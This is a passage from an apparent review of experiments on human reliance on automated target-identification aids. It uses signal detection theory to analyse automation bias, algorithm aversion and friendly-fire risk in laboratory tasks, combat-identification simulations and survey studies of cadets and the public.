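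The kind of accuracy figure people see may also affect their thresholds. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of an aid that was their only source of information about whether a product was faulty. All the students knew the payoffs and how common faults were. One group also saw the aid's hit and false alarm rates, and another saw the chance of a fault after each of its signals. All three groups chose poor thresholds, but those who saw the chance of a fault came closest to the best setting. For a weapon operator, the equivalent figure would be the 72% chance that an object labelled "target" really is a target, which someone would have to update whenever the base rate changed.

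An aid's accuracy can also change during use. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people in an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which an aid lost 0%, 5% or 10% of its reliability. The reanalysis found that people were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer. They were less likely to report small losses if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%. Someone who has learned to trust a good aid may therefore keep using the same cutoffs for some time after it starts to deteriorate.

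### Small shifts or occasional deference

A narrow gap between a person's average cutoffs can arise in two ways. The person may shift the cutoff too little after every label, or may accept the label without question on some trials and ignore it on the others. Both habits produce more "target" decisions after a "target" label, and Bartlett and McCarley could not tell them apart by how well they fitted the data.

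Bartlett and McCarley preferred the account in which people shift their cutoffs too little. Under that account, participants throughout the group showed the same shortfall, which agreed with the older evidence for sluggish beta. The deference account could fit the data only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always, which they thought unlikely.

The difference affects how many non-targets a weapon operator attacks. Suppose an operator with a d' of 2 uses the aid from the running example, which wrongly labels 54 non-targets "target" in every 1,000 objects. If the operator gives every label half its proper weight, the operator attacks 10 of those non-targets and the total loss is 70. If the operator accepts half the labels blindly and ignores the rest, the operator attacks 29 of them and the total loss is 97, which is also the loss without an aid.

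The two operators also make different mistakes. An operator who shifts the cutoff too little will still refuse to attack an object that is plainly a bus, while one who defers on some trials will attack it if the label appears on one of those trials. Bartlett and McCarley proposed testing the accounts by varying the strength of the person's own evidence, since only a person who uses a cutoff will overrule the aid more often when that evidence is strong.

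*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the accounts in two experiments at two levels of difficulty. Participants classified numerical readings as signal or noise with the help of an aid. In the best-fitting model, a person chooses at random on each trial between two strategies, using shifted cutoffs or deferring to the aid some of the time. This weakens the case that sluggish cutoffs are a complete explanation. It also means that an average cutoff calculated from a person's decisions, including those in Douer and Meyer's experiments, may not be one the person ever used.

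The remedies also differ. Telling operators how reliable a label is might correct cutoff shifts that are too small, but it would do little for an operator who sometimes approves a label without looking at the object.

### Better aids and harder tasks

The weak participants in Douer and Meyer's experiment fell furthest short when they had the better aid. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 127 participants each worked with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task between groups. They compared each person's aided performance with the best that person could have achieved, using the method in *Online Supplement 1*.

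Performance was below the best possible level in every condition. The gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. *Leaving money on the table* concludes that people do not increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid improves or the task becomes harder.

Douer and Meyer's results fit this conclusion. Measured in ln β, the stronger of their two aids warranted 2.4 times as much weight as the weaker one, but participants gave it only about 1.6 times as much. Harder tasks call for a wider gap between the cutoffs, and people who widen it too little will fall further short of the optimal gap.

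*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Performance came closer to the best possible level as the aid got worse. According to the thesis, this was only because the best policy with a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. A small shortfall with a poor aid therefore does not show that people use it skilfully, since someone who ignored every aid would look almost perfect with a bad one and very inefficient with a good one.

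Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments, including Meyer's production task, that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. These results suggest that people start with moderate trust in an aid and adjust it too little in either direction. Such operators would need more encouragement to follow an excellent aid and a clear warning to disregard a bad one.

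Meyer and Kuchar describe an exception, a 1974 study by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. Participants usually gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly accurate, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was still the better evidence. A good aid can therefore reduce the operator's own sensitivity, which is fixed in the model.

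In another study that Meyer and Kuchar review, Botzer, Meyer and Parmet (2013) varied the effort needed to judge an image by changing the contrast between its light and dark areas. The contrast did not affect how strongly participants responded to the aid. They responded more to an accurate aid than to a less accurate one, but the difference was again too small.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Some of those misses would occur even with the best cutoff. For an unaided operator with a d' of 2 and a payoff ratio of 2/3, the best cutoff catches 69% of targets at a base rate of 0.2 and only 39% at a base rate of 0.05. A rise in misses therefore does not by itself show that the operator has become careless, and one has to compare the operator's cutoff with the best one for the new base rate.

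Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett tested whether an automated aid helps when targets are rare (*Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*). Participants quickly judged the length of a bar over at least 800 trials. They worked without support, with an aid, with a line on the screen marking the threshold, or with both. The supports improved sensitivity, but participants used their time no more efficiently with them than without, and often less efficiently. The results also depended heavily on the order in which participants used the displays, so it is hard to say how much any one display would help a new user.

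In a review of the manuscript, Jason McCarley warned against treating aids as a cure for the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare enough, most alarms from even a very sensitive aid are false, as they are for the aid in the running example at a base rate of 0.05.

An operator who adjusts too little to a low base rate can appear to trust the aid too much. At a base rate of 0.05, the aid wrongly labels 65 non-targets "target" in every 1,000 objects. With the optimal cutoff, an operator with a d' of 2 would engage 9 of them. If the same operator gives the label its proper weight but allows for only half the effect of the base rate and payoffs on ln β, the number rises to 21. An investigator might mistake this for automation bias. Training the operator to distrust the label would reduce the mistaken attacks, but it would not correct the operator's misjudgment of how rare targets are.

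### Stakes, participants and evidence

The great strength of these experiments is their exact comparison with a best policy, but the participants had little to gain from following that policy. Douer and Meyer paid each student 40 shekels (about $12) and held a draw in each group for a further 100 shekels, with each student's chance of winning weighted by score. The four points that weak participants lost by overruling the strong aid hardly changed anyone's chance of winning. In one of their experiments, Bartlett and McCarley added five points for each correct answer and subtracted five for each error. This did not clearly improve participants' use of the aid, but they received the same $10 whatever their score.

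Winterfeldt and Edwards thought larger payments were the most obvious way to make people care about the exact cutoff, and they cited an experiment that paid students up to $10 for a single response. Higher stakes might move a weapon operator's cutoffs closer to the best ones, but they might also make the operator fear one kind of error so much that the experimenter's payoffs no longer match what the operator wants.

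Most participants were young students. About four in five of those in Douer and Meyer's experiments were from the engineering faculty, so unfamiliarity with numbers probably does not explain their mistakes. They had only 100 trials with each aid, whereas a trained operator may use the same system for months. Longer experience should help only if operators find out whether their decisions were right. Douer and Meyer's participants found out after every trial, but an operator who decides not to fire may never learn what the object was.

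The aids in these experiments also had evidence that was independent of the participant's. When an operator and an aid examine the same image, they share much of their evidence, so the operator should give the aid's label less weight. The half-weight that hurt performance in the laboratory could then be about right. Caution is sensible with everyday devices that mostly show people what they can already see, and participants may have learned it there, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

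Finally, the experiments by Douer and Meyer and by Bartlett and McCarley used tasks in which the best unaided β was 1. This isolates the effect of the label, but it leaves out operators' tendency to adjust too little for base rates and payoffs in real tasks. If operators in the running example adjust only half as far as they should, both for the label and for base rates and payoffs, the cutoffs become −0.34 and 0.52 instead of −0.67 and 1.05. The loss rises only from 62 to 73, as the flat maximum would suggest, but the number of non-targets engaged rises from 35 to 61.

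## Combat identification experiments

Combat identification means telling friends, enemies and neutral parties apart before firing. Farrell (2022) notes in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* that the evidence for making these distinctions is often sparse. Experiments on combat identification use human figures in uniform instead of rectangles and dots, and some of the participants are soldiers. But researchers have less control over the payoffs in these experiments, so they can seldom calculate the best cutoff exactly.

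### Interrogation aids

Many of these experiments use an interrogation aid, which sends a coded signal to whatever the weapon is pointing at. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes one for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. When a gunner uses the laser rangefinder or presses a button, the aid sends an encrypted query to the vehicle in the sights. If that vehicle is friendly, its transponder (a device that replies automatically) sends an encrypted reply, and a light comes on in the gunner's sight. If no reply arrives, the gunner hears a voice message saying that the target is unknown. The exchange takes less than a second.

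A reply is strong evidence of a friend, although an enemy might fake one. Silence could come from an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Peri makes the same point about aircraft and adds that friendly crews sometimes have to depart from the procedures that would identify them.

In signal detection terms, a reply is a "non-target" label and silence is a weak "target" label. The strength of the "target" label depends on who else is in the area. The table uses the running example of 200 enemies, 800 non-targets, a payoff ratio of 2/3 and an operator with a d' of 2. It assumes that enemies never reply and that one friendly transponder in ten fails.

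| The 800 non-targets | Silent non-targets | Chance of a target after silence | Operator's cutoff after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All friends | 80 | 71% | −0.66 |
| Half friends, half civilians | 440 | 31% | 0.19 |
| All civilians | 800 | 20% | 0.49 |

Silence alone raises the chance that a figure is an enemy above the required 40% in the first row but not in the second, although the device and its fault rate are the same. In the third row, silence carries no information, so the operator should use the unaided cutoff. A reply is still informative if friends who might send one are present. In the first row, even if one enemy in 50 could fake a reply, a figure that replied would have less than a 1% chance of being an enemy.

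Farrell argues that an automated identification method must convey not only uncertainty but also ambiguity and ignorance to its user. The word "unknown" conveys ignorance, but the gunner still has to turn it into a probability, which requires knowing how many civilians and faulty transponders are in the area.

### Following wrong labels and overruling right ones

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) had 91 college students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and report whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and the others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested detection rather than identification, because the students did not have to tell friend from enemy.

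The researchers compared misuse (errors made by following the aid) with disuse (errors made by ignoring it). The rates were 27% for misuse and 13% for disuse, and misuse was more common at every level of reliability. Even the best policy involves following many wrong labels, so the higher misuse rate doesn't necessarily show automation bias. In the running example, the operator with a d' of 2 should follow 45% of the aid's wrong labels and overrule only 2% of its right ones.

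The best policy for the students can be roughly estimated by treating the two rates as shares of the aid's wrong and right answers, and by assuming that half the slides contained a soldier, that the aid and the students each made both kinds of error equally often, and that their evidence was independent. The observed rates then imply a d' of about 1.7 for the students' own eyesight, and the table shows what a student with that d' should have done.

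| Aid's accuracy | Wrong answers followed under the best policy | Right answers overruled under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 2% |
| 75% | 41% | 7% |
| 60% | 26% | 14% |

The observed rates of 27% misuse and 13% disuse almost match the best policy for the least accurate aid. With the 90% aid, a student with those rates would have been right 86% of the time, less often than by always following the aid. The observed rates are averages over three aids, so they don't show how each group behaved. Still, the misuse rate can be higher than the disuse rate even when people give a good aid too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley found they did in the laboratory.

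### Using response bias to measure reliance

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants do a simulated shooting task with and without a rifle-mounted interrogation aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance as the difference in response bias between conditions.

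The measure works because some friends in a combat identification task have faulty transponders, so the silent figures include both friends and enemies. A researcher can therefore calculate the participant's cutoff after silence from those figures alone. Subtracting that cutoff from the unaided cutoff gives what Wiczorek and Meyer call compliance, with silence treated as the alert. A general dislike of shooting raises both cutoffs, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

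Suppose half of all figures are enemies and a participant has a d' of 1.5. If 67% of silent figures are enemies, silence makes the odds of an enemy 2 to 1, and the cutoff should fall by ln 2 / 1.5, or 0.46. If 80% are enemies, the odds are 4 to 1 and the cutoff should fall by 0.92. A participant whose cutoff falls by 0.46 in both cases adjusts correctly in the first but only half as much as they should in the second.

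The method cannot measure reliance on a reply if enemies never reply, because the figures that reply then include no enemies from which to calculate a hit rate. It also assumes that silence leaves the participant's d' unchanged and that the participant uses one cutoff throughout, which later work by Tikhomirov and colleagues makes doubtful.

Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their response bias to that reliability more appropriately than those who had to work it out. Trust in the aid's feedback was correlated with what participants believed about its reliability and with how much they relied on it, but belief and reliance were not correlated with each other. Soldiers' estimates of an aid's accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will shoot when it gives no signal.

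Experts also respond to an aid's reliability. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 professional analysts of radar images with an automatic system that marked possible targets. When the system was more reliable, the analysts had more hits and more false alarms. Setter and colleagues concluded that reliability had changed the analysts' criterion but not their performance as such. A more reliable aid calls for a lower cutoff for marked objects, but it should also raise effective sensitivity, so the analysts seem to have missed much of the benefit.

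Wang and colleagues told participants how reliable the aid was, which is practical only if its reliability stays constant. In the table above, the meaning of the aid's silence changes as soon as civilians arrive. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore studied how to build reliability information into the aid itself. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, considers a headset that would show soldiers a yes-or-no threat assessment and an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. The estimate could give soldiers some of the information that a yes-or-no label leaves out, provided they use it, but Bartlett and McCarley's participants apparently ignored a similar number.

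Another approach is an aid that estimates its own reliability. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues collected baseline data from 35 people doing a simulated maritime threat assessment task, to prepare for adding Cognitive Shadow, a system that models how experts decide. Such an aid might catch an expert's lapses. But if it learns the expert's strategy, it may also repeat the expert's consistent mistakes, so it would not be an independent check.

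### When the aid's information is out of date

In Bryant and Smith's 2011 experiments, people played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked past one at a time, and friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming. In the first experiment, 24 people did the task without an aid, with an interrogation aid on the rifle and with a handheld map showing friendly soldiers as blue dots. Both aids raised d', increased hits and reduced the number of friends shot, and neither was clearly better.

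Both aids worked perfectly and every figure was either a friend or an enemy, so an unlit light on the rifle always meant an enemy. The experiment shows that people benefit from an unambiguous aid, but it does not test how they handle the ambiguity of getting no signal in the field.

The second experiment, with another 24 people, made the map less reliable. In two of the four blocks, the blue dots lagged ten seconds behind the friendly soldiers' real positions. Participants shot significantly more friendly soldiers in those blocks, while the hit rate stayed above 90%. The researchers told participants about the delay before the second delayed block, but telling them made no difference. When the map returned to real time, the errors fell to their earlier level.

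A fault in this kind of aid harms friends more than it helps enemies, because it makes some friends look unidentified, while enemies were unidentified already. If the failure rate of friendly transponders in the first row of the interrogation table rises from 10% to 40%, an operator who keeps the cutoff of −0.66 after silence still engages 190 of the 200 enemies, but the number of friends engaged rises from 29 to 118. Raising the cutoff to 0.03, as the formula now requires, would reduce these numbers to 167 enemies and 48 friends.

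The participants warned about the delay could have made such an adjustment but did not, although Wang and colleagues' participants did use what they were told. One difference is that users who know an aid's reliability know how much weight to give it, whereas users told that "the map is ten seconds old" must work out what that means for each figure in view. The warned block also always came after the unwarned one, so participants may have carried on as before.

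Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, found a similar pattern with live fire. Twelve military police soldiers shot at friendly and threat targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. An identification aid on the rifle was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both poorer vision and lower reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, but neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. Using the aid did not slow them in any practical sense.

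Darker goggles should lower d', which would increase both misses and mistaken engagements if the soldiers kept a fixed cutoff at the midpoint. If only mistaken engagements increased, the soldiers must have become more willing to fire as their view got worse. But with 12 soldiers, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate rise in misses.

### Finding a figure and identifying it

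Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the system detects every object in the area. But a soldier may also fail to notice an enemy, and an aid that highlights figures can help with that even if it doesn't identify them as friend or enemy. However, if the algorithm was trained mostly on pictures of enemy soldiers, it will detect enemies more readily than friends, so a highlighted figure is more likely to be an enemy.

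In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested how well 28 soldiers detected and identified targets in an immersive virtual environment. An aid highlighted human figures, and the researchers varied whether it was more likely to highlight enemies or friends. The aid helped the soldiers find more figures, especially when the task was harder. The soldiers also identified highlighted figures more accurately than others. Their criterion for highlighted figures shifted in the direction of the aid's bias, but by less than it should have. People also adjust too little in laboratory tasks. The participants in this study were trained soldiers, who had to infer the aid's bias from which figures it highlighted.

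Researchers need to separate the two effects because better detection can look like better identification. Suppose a soldier notices 60% of all figures and shoots 84% of the enemies and 16% of the friends among them. The soldier's d' for identification is 2. Now an unbiased aid raises the share of figures noticed to 90% and changes nothing else. The soldier shoots 76% of all enemies instead of 50%. A researcher who calculated d' from all the figures present would see it rise from 1.3 to 1.8, although the soldier is no better at telling friends from enemies.

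The soldier also shoots 14% of all friends instead of 10%, only because the soldier notices more of them. An aid that finds people can therefore increase friendly fire even if it misleads no one about whether those people are friends. To prevent this, the soldier would need a stricter cutoff or better evidence about identity, and highlighting people does not provide either by itself.

### When friends and enemies look alike

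Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, used the same game to study what happens when cues become less reliable. The 30 participants were employees and students, and they had no aid. Friends and enemies differed in four ways: uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether they paused. Each participant completed ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. All the cues were reliable in the first and last blocks. In each of the other eight, two figures on one side had a single feature that normally belonged to the other side, such as a friend carrying an AK-47.

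Participants shot more than 80% of the enemies and between 15% and 25% of the friends in every block. Bryant and Smith found no significant change in d' or in the rate of shooting friends, but the hit rate and the criterion varied between blocks. They concluded that uncertain cues shift people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. On their account, participants became slightly more willing to fire when enemies had misleading features, and much more cautious when friends did.

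The shift was probably in the opposite direction to the one Bryant and Smith report. They treat a positive c as a readiness to fire, but under the formula they print, a positive value means caution. Their hit rates are consistent with the formula. When two enemies wore the friendly uniform, c was positive and participants shot the fewest enemies of any block. When two friends walked towards the participant, as enemies normally did, c was negative and participants shot the most enemies.

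Participants may also not have moved their cutoffs at all. Suppose a participant with a d' of 2 keeps the cutoff at the midpoint, but two of the ten enemies look so ambiguous that the participant shoots them only half the time. The overall hit rate falls from 84% to 77%. Across the whole block, the calculated c rises from 0 to 0.12 and d' falls from 2 to about 1.75, even though the participant applied the same standard to every figure. The shifts in the experiment were about this large, and no block's c differed significantly from the first block's. A drop in d' of about 0.25 would be hard to detect with 20 figures per block.

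Another reason to doubt the finding on sensitivity (d') is that the report gives exactly the same test statistic for d' as for the rate of shooting friends, which looks like a copying error. d' did fall in the study by Cantelon and colleagues, where soldiers saw uniforms with blended patterns. Those patterns made every figure ambiguous, which is a much stronger test than changing one of four features on two figures in 20.

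### Payoffs set by a story

Participants in Bryant and Smith's pilot studies worried so much about shooting friends that the researchers considered them overly cautious. For the 2011 experiments, the researchers therefore told participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage and could only be stopped at the checkpoint. The story made missing an enemy seem worse, which lowers the payoff ratio by an unspecified amount. Without a specified ratio, there is no best cutoff to compare participants against, and no basis for calling the pilot participants too cautious.

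One can estimate the payoff ratio that participants acted on by working backwards from their behaviour, as Kaivanto and Steel do. In the 2009 experiment, half the figures were enemies, and participants failed to shoot enemies about as often as they shot friends. Their cutoff was therefore near the midpoint and their β near 1, which implies a payoff ratio of about 1. They behaved as though killing a comrade were no worse than letting an enemy pass. Bryant and Smith needed frequent errors to compare the blocks statistically, though they remark that no commander would want so many friends shot.

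Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Participants heard the same story whether the map was delayed or up to date, so the story cannot explain why they shot more friends with the delayed map. But the size of the effect may well differ when the friends are real. Bryant and Smith expect weather, stress and other field conditions to weaken or change many of the effects they observed.

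The base rate in these games is also artificial. Participants in the 2009 study knew that about half the figures would be enemies, whereas a soldier at a real checkpoint may see hundreds of civilians for every attacker. The researchers decided when the simulated aids would be wrong, so these experiments are evidence about how people respond to errors, whatever technology produces them, but not about how often a current AI system would make them.

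### Expectation and training

Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, argue that soldiers who shoot friendly troops usually know which cues to look for, but that expectation and stress affect how they interpret those cues, so they start looking for reasons to fire instead of reasons not to. Their example is a pilot who hears that only enemies are north of a river and fires too soon at the first thing seen there.

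In signal detection terms, the briefing gives the pilot a base rate. If the briefing is right, lowering the cutoff is the correct response rather than a bias. Suppose it implies that 95% of objects north of the river are targets. At a payoff ratio of 2/3, β* is 0.035, and a pilot with a d' of 2 should use a cutoff of −1.67. That pilot will engage 75% of any non-targets there. If the true base rate is 20%, a pilot using the optimal cutoff would engage 7% of them. Training the pilot to identify vehicles better would reduce the harm, as would a briefing that was more accurate or stated how uncertain the information was.

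Greitzer and Andrews ask whether maps of friendly positions could improve soldiers' expectations of what they will see. Bryant and Smith's work with a delayed map suggests that such maps can also worsen those expectations, because an empty area on the map can lead soldiers to expect that anyone who appears there is an enemy.

Training could raise d', move the criterion or both, and an evaluator cannot tell which from a count of friendly-fire errors alone. Suppose a course reduces the share of friends that trainees shoot from 16% to 7%. If their d' was 2 before and after, they have only become more cautious, and the share of enemies they shoot has fallen from 84% to 69%. If they still shoot 84% of enemies, their d' has risen from 2 to about 2.5. The evaluator therefore has to test trainees on enemies as well as friends.

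Greitzer and Andrews recommend extended practice, because well-learned skills resist stress better. They also recommend scenarios with surprises that contradict what trainees expect. The practice should help maintain d' under pressure, and the surprises are meant to stop trainees from lowering their cutoff because of a briefing alone. But if most training scenarios contain a surprise, trainees may learn to expect disguised friends far more often than they really occur, and hesitate when an enemy appears.

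These are proposals for research, and Greitzer and Andrews present no data on whether they work. They say the assumption that better-trained soldiers are less prone to bias still needs testing. They also ask how managing emotions, which uses some of soldiers' limited attention, affects their decisions. If it leaves less attention for the figure in the sights, training that corrects the criterion could also lower d'.

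## Survey experiments on advice about targets

In a typical survey experiment, respondents identify an object, see advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and can then change their answer. These surveys have sampled people in many countries, and a few have sampled cadets and serving personnel. Each respondent makes only about ten decisions, so researchers count changed answers instead of estimating decision thresholds.

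### What a changed answer measures

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) define automation bias as changing an answer to follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion as rejecting correct advice. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* defines algorithm aversion more narrowly, as preferring human judgment after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if the algorithm does better on average. Respondents in these surveys do not learn whether the advice was right, so they cannot be reacting to its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone who rejects correct advice may simply be confident in their first answer.

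In signal detection terms, the first answer depends on the unaided cutoff and the final answer on one of the two contingent cutoffs. People change their answer when the object's score lies between the unaided cutoff and the contingent cutoff that applies. In the running example, an operator with a d' of 2 would at first not engage an object with a score of 0.2, because the unaided cutoff is 0.49. After a "target" label the cutoff drops to −0.67, so the operator would engage it.

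Even the best policy produces both kinds of error, as with misuse and disuse, so neither error by itself shows that people give the advice the wrong weight. This operator switches to the wrong answer 32% of the time when the first answer is right and the aid's label is wrong, and keeps a wrong first answer 23% of the time when the label is right.

### Nine thousand adults identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The countries were spread across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, and included the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured.

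The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described each adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was correct. Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would overestimate how well they understood it. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often respondents would change their answer after AI advice.

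| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curves have the predicted shape, but the upper end of the knowledge curve is based on only 25 respondents who answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The rates also combine changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones, so although people followed AI advice most at the peak, they may not have followed it too much there.

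Confidence in the adviser had a small effect on whether respondents changed their answers. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by about 1.7 percentage points, while making the task harder raised it by 3.5 points. The description mainly affected people who already trusted AI more than average. Respondents followed human analysts more than AI when the advisers were extensively tested, but followed AI more when the advisers were still in testing.

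Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by the number of practice rounds a respondent got right. Respondents who got none right changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. But a practice score also measures skill, and people who are better at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones should change their answers less often even if they are no more confident.

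Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.15. If a respondent with that d' believed that the advice was right just 60% of the time, the cutoff after "enemy" should fall to −2.7, which means accepting nearly all advice that contradicts the first answer. Respondents changed their answers in 23% of all rounds. Since random advice contradicts the first answer in about half of all rounds, they accepted roughly 46% of the advice that contradicted them, assuming they rarely changed an answer the adviser had agreed with.

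That is far too little for advice that is right 60% of the time, but too much for the advice the respondents received, which was right only by chance. They had no way to tell which kind it was.

### Cadets compared with young civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from military personnel on this task. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed the survey to 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

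The researchers tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, perhaps because military work rewards fast decisions. The second was that they would show less, because of their training. The third was that they would show less algorithm aversion. The tests used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

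| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The results contradict the first hypothesis and support the second. In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The researchers found no significant difference in algorithm aversion, so the results don't support the third hypothesis.

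Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. These rates come from the paper's main text, where the overall rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, and the paper does not explain the difference. By either count, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

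The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If half the advice was correct, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds. Their first answers were right 77% of the time, so they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 of those rounds. Yet the paper reports 229 rejections of correct advice. Most of these must be rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right.

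Even a cadet who followed all the advice would then appear to reject correct advice in 38% of rounds. The data therefore cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms and that aversion is more common than automation bias.

The difference in automation bias looks real, but it could be largely because the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. Their practice scores imply a d' of about 1.48, compared with 0.10 for the public. The table shows how often respondents whose first answer was right should change it when the advice contradicts it. It assumes that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, that both errors are equally bad, and that the adviser's evidence is independent of the respondent's.

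| How often the advice is right | Cadet (d' = 1.48) | Member of the public (d' = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 45% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 70% | nearly 100% |

If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, the cadets abandoned about 10% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them, and the public about 35%. The cadets' rate would be about right for an adviser with 60% accuracy and much too low for one with 80%. The public's rate, though higher, would be too low for any adviser noticeably better than chance, so by that standard the public gave the advice too little weight.

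Kahn and colleagues adjusted for scores from five practice rounds, but these are a rough measure of skill. Any remaining difference in skill would look like an effect of being a cadet. They suggest that education about AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to this explanation, because knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

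The cadets were volunteers from a single course and received a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design captures only harmful changes of answer. It cannot show whether someone would fail to act because an aid gave no warning.

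### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the consequences more vivid by showing participants in a simulated drone mission photographs of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

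The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a robot that was either physically present or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 people took part online with one of three virtual robots, some more humanlike than others.

| | Students | Online participants |
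|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identifications correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more humanlike manner had only a small effect. Participants almost never changed an answer the robot agreed with.

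On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed and 8 to 9 points less confident when it disagreed. Among participants the robot disagreed with, those who kept their answer had an initial confidence of about 66, compared with about 50 for those who changed it. This difference would be expected if people shift a cutoff, because advice would then overturn only answers based on weak evidence. If people deferred at random, they would give up confident and doubtful answers equally often.

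If enemies and civilians are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the students' rate of 58.3% is best for a robot that is right about 75% of the time, and the online participants' rate is best for one that is right about 69% of the time. Both groups therefore acted as though the robot was slightly more accurate than they were. Online participants also rated the robot above themselves when asked how well each could do the task.

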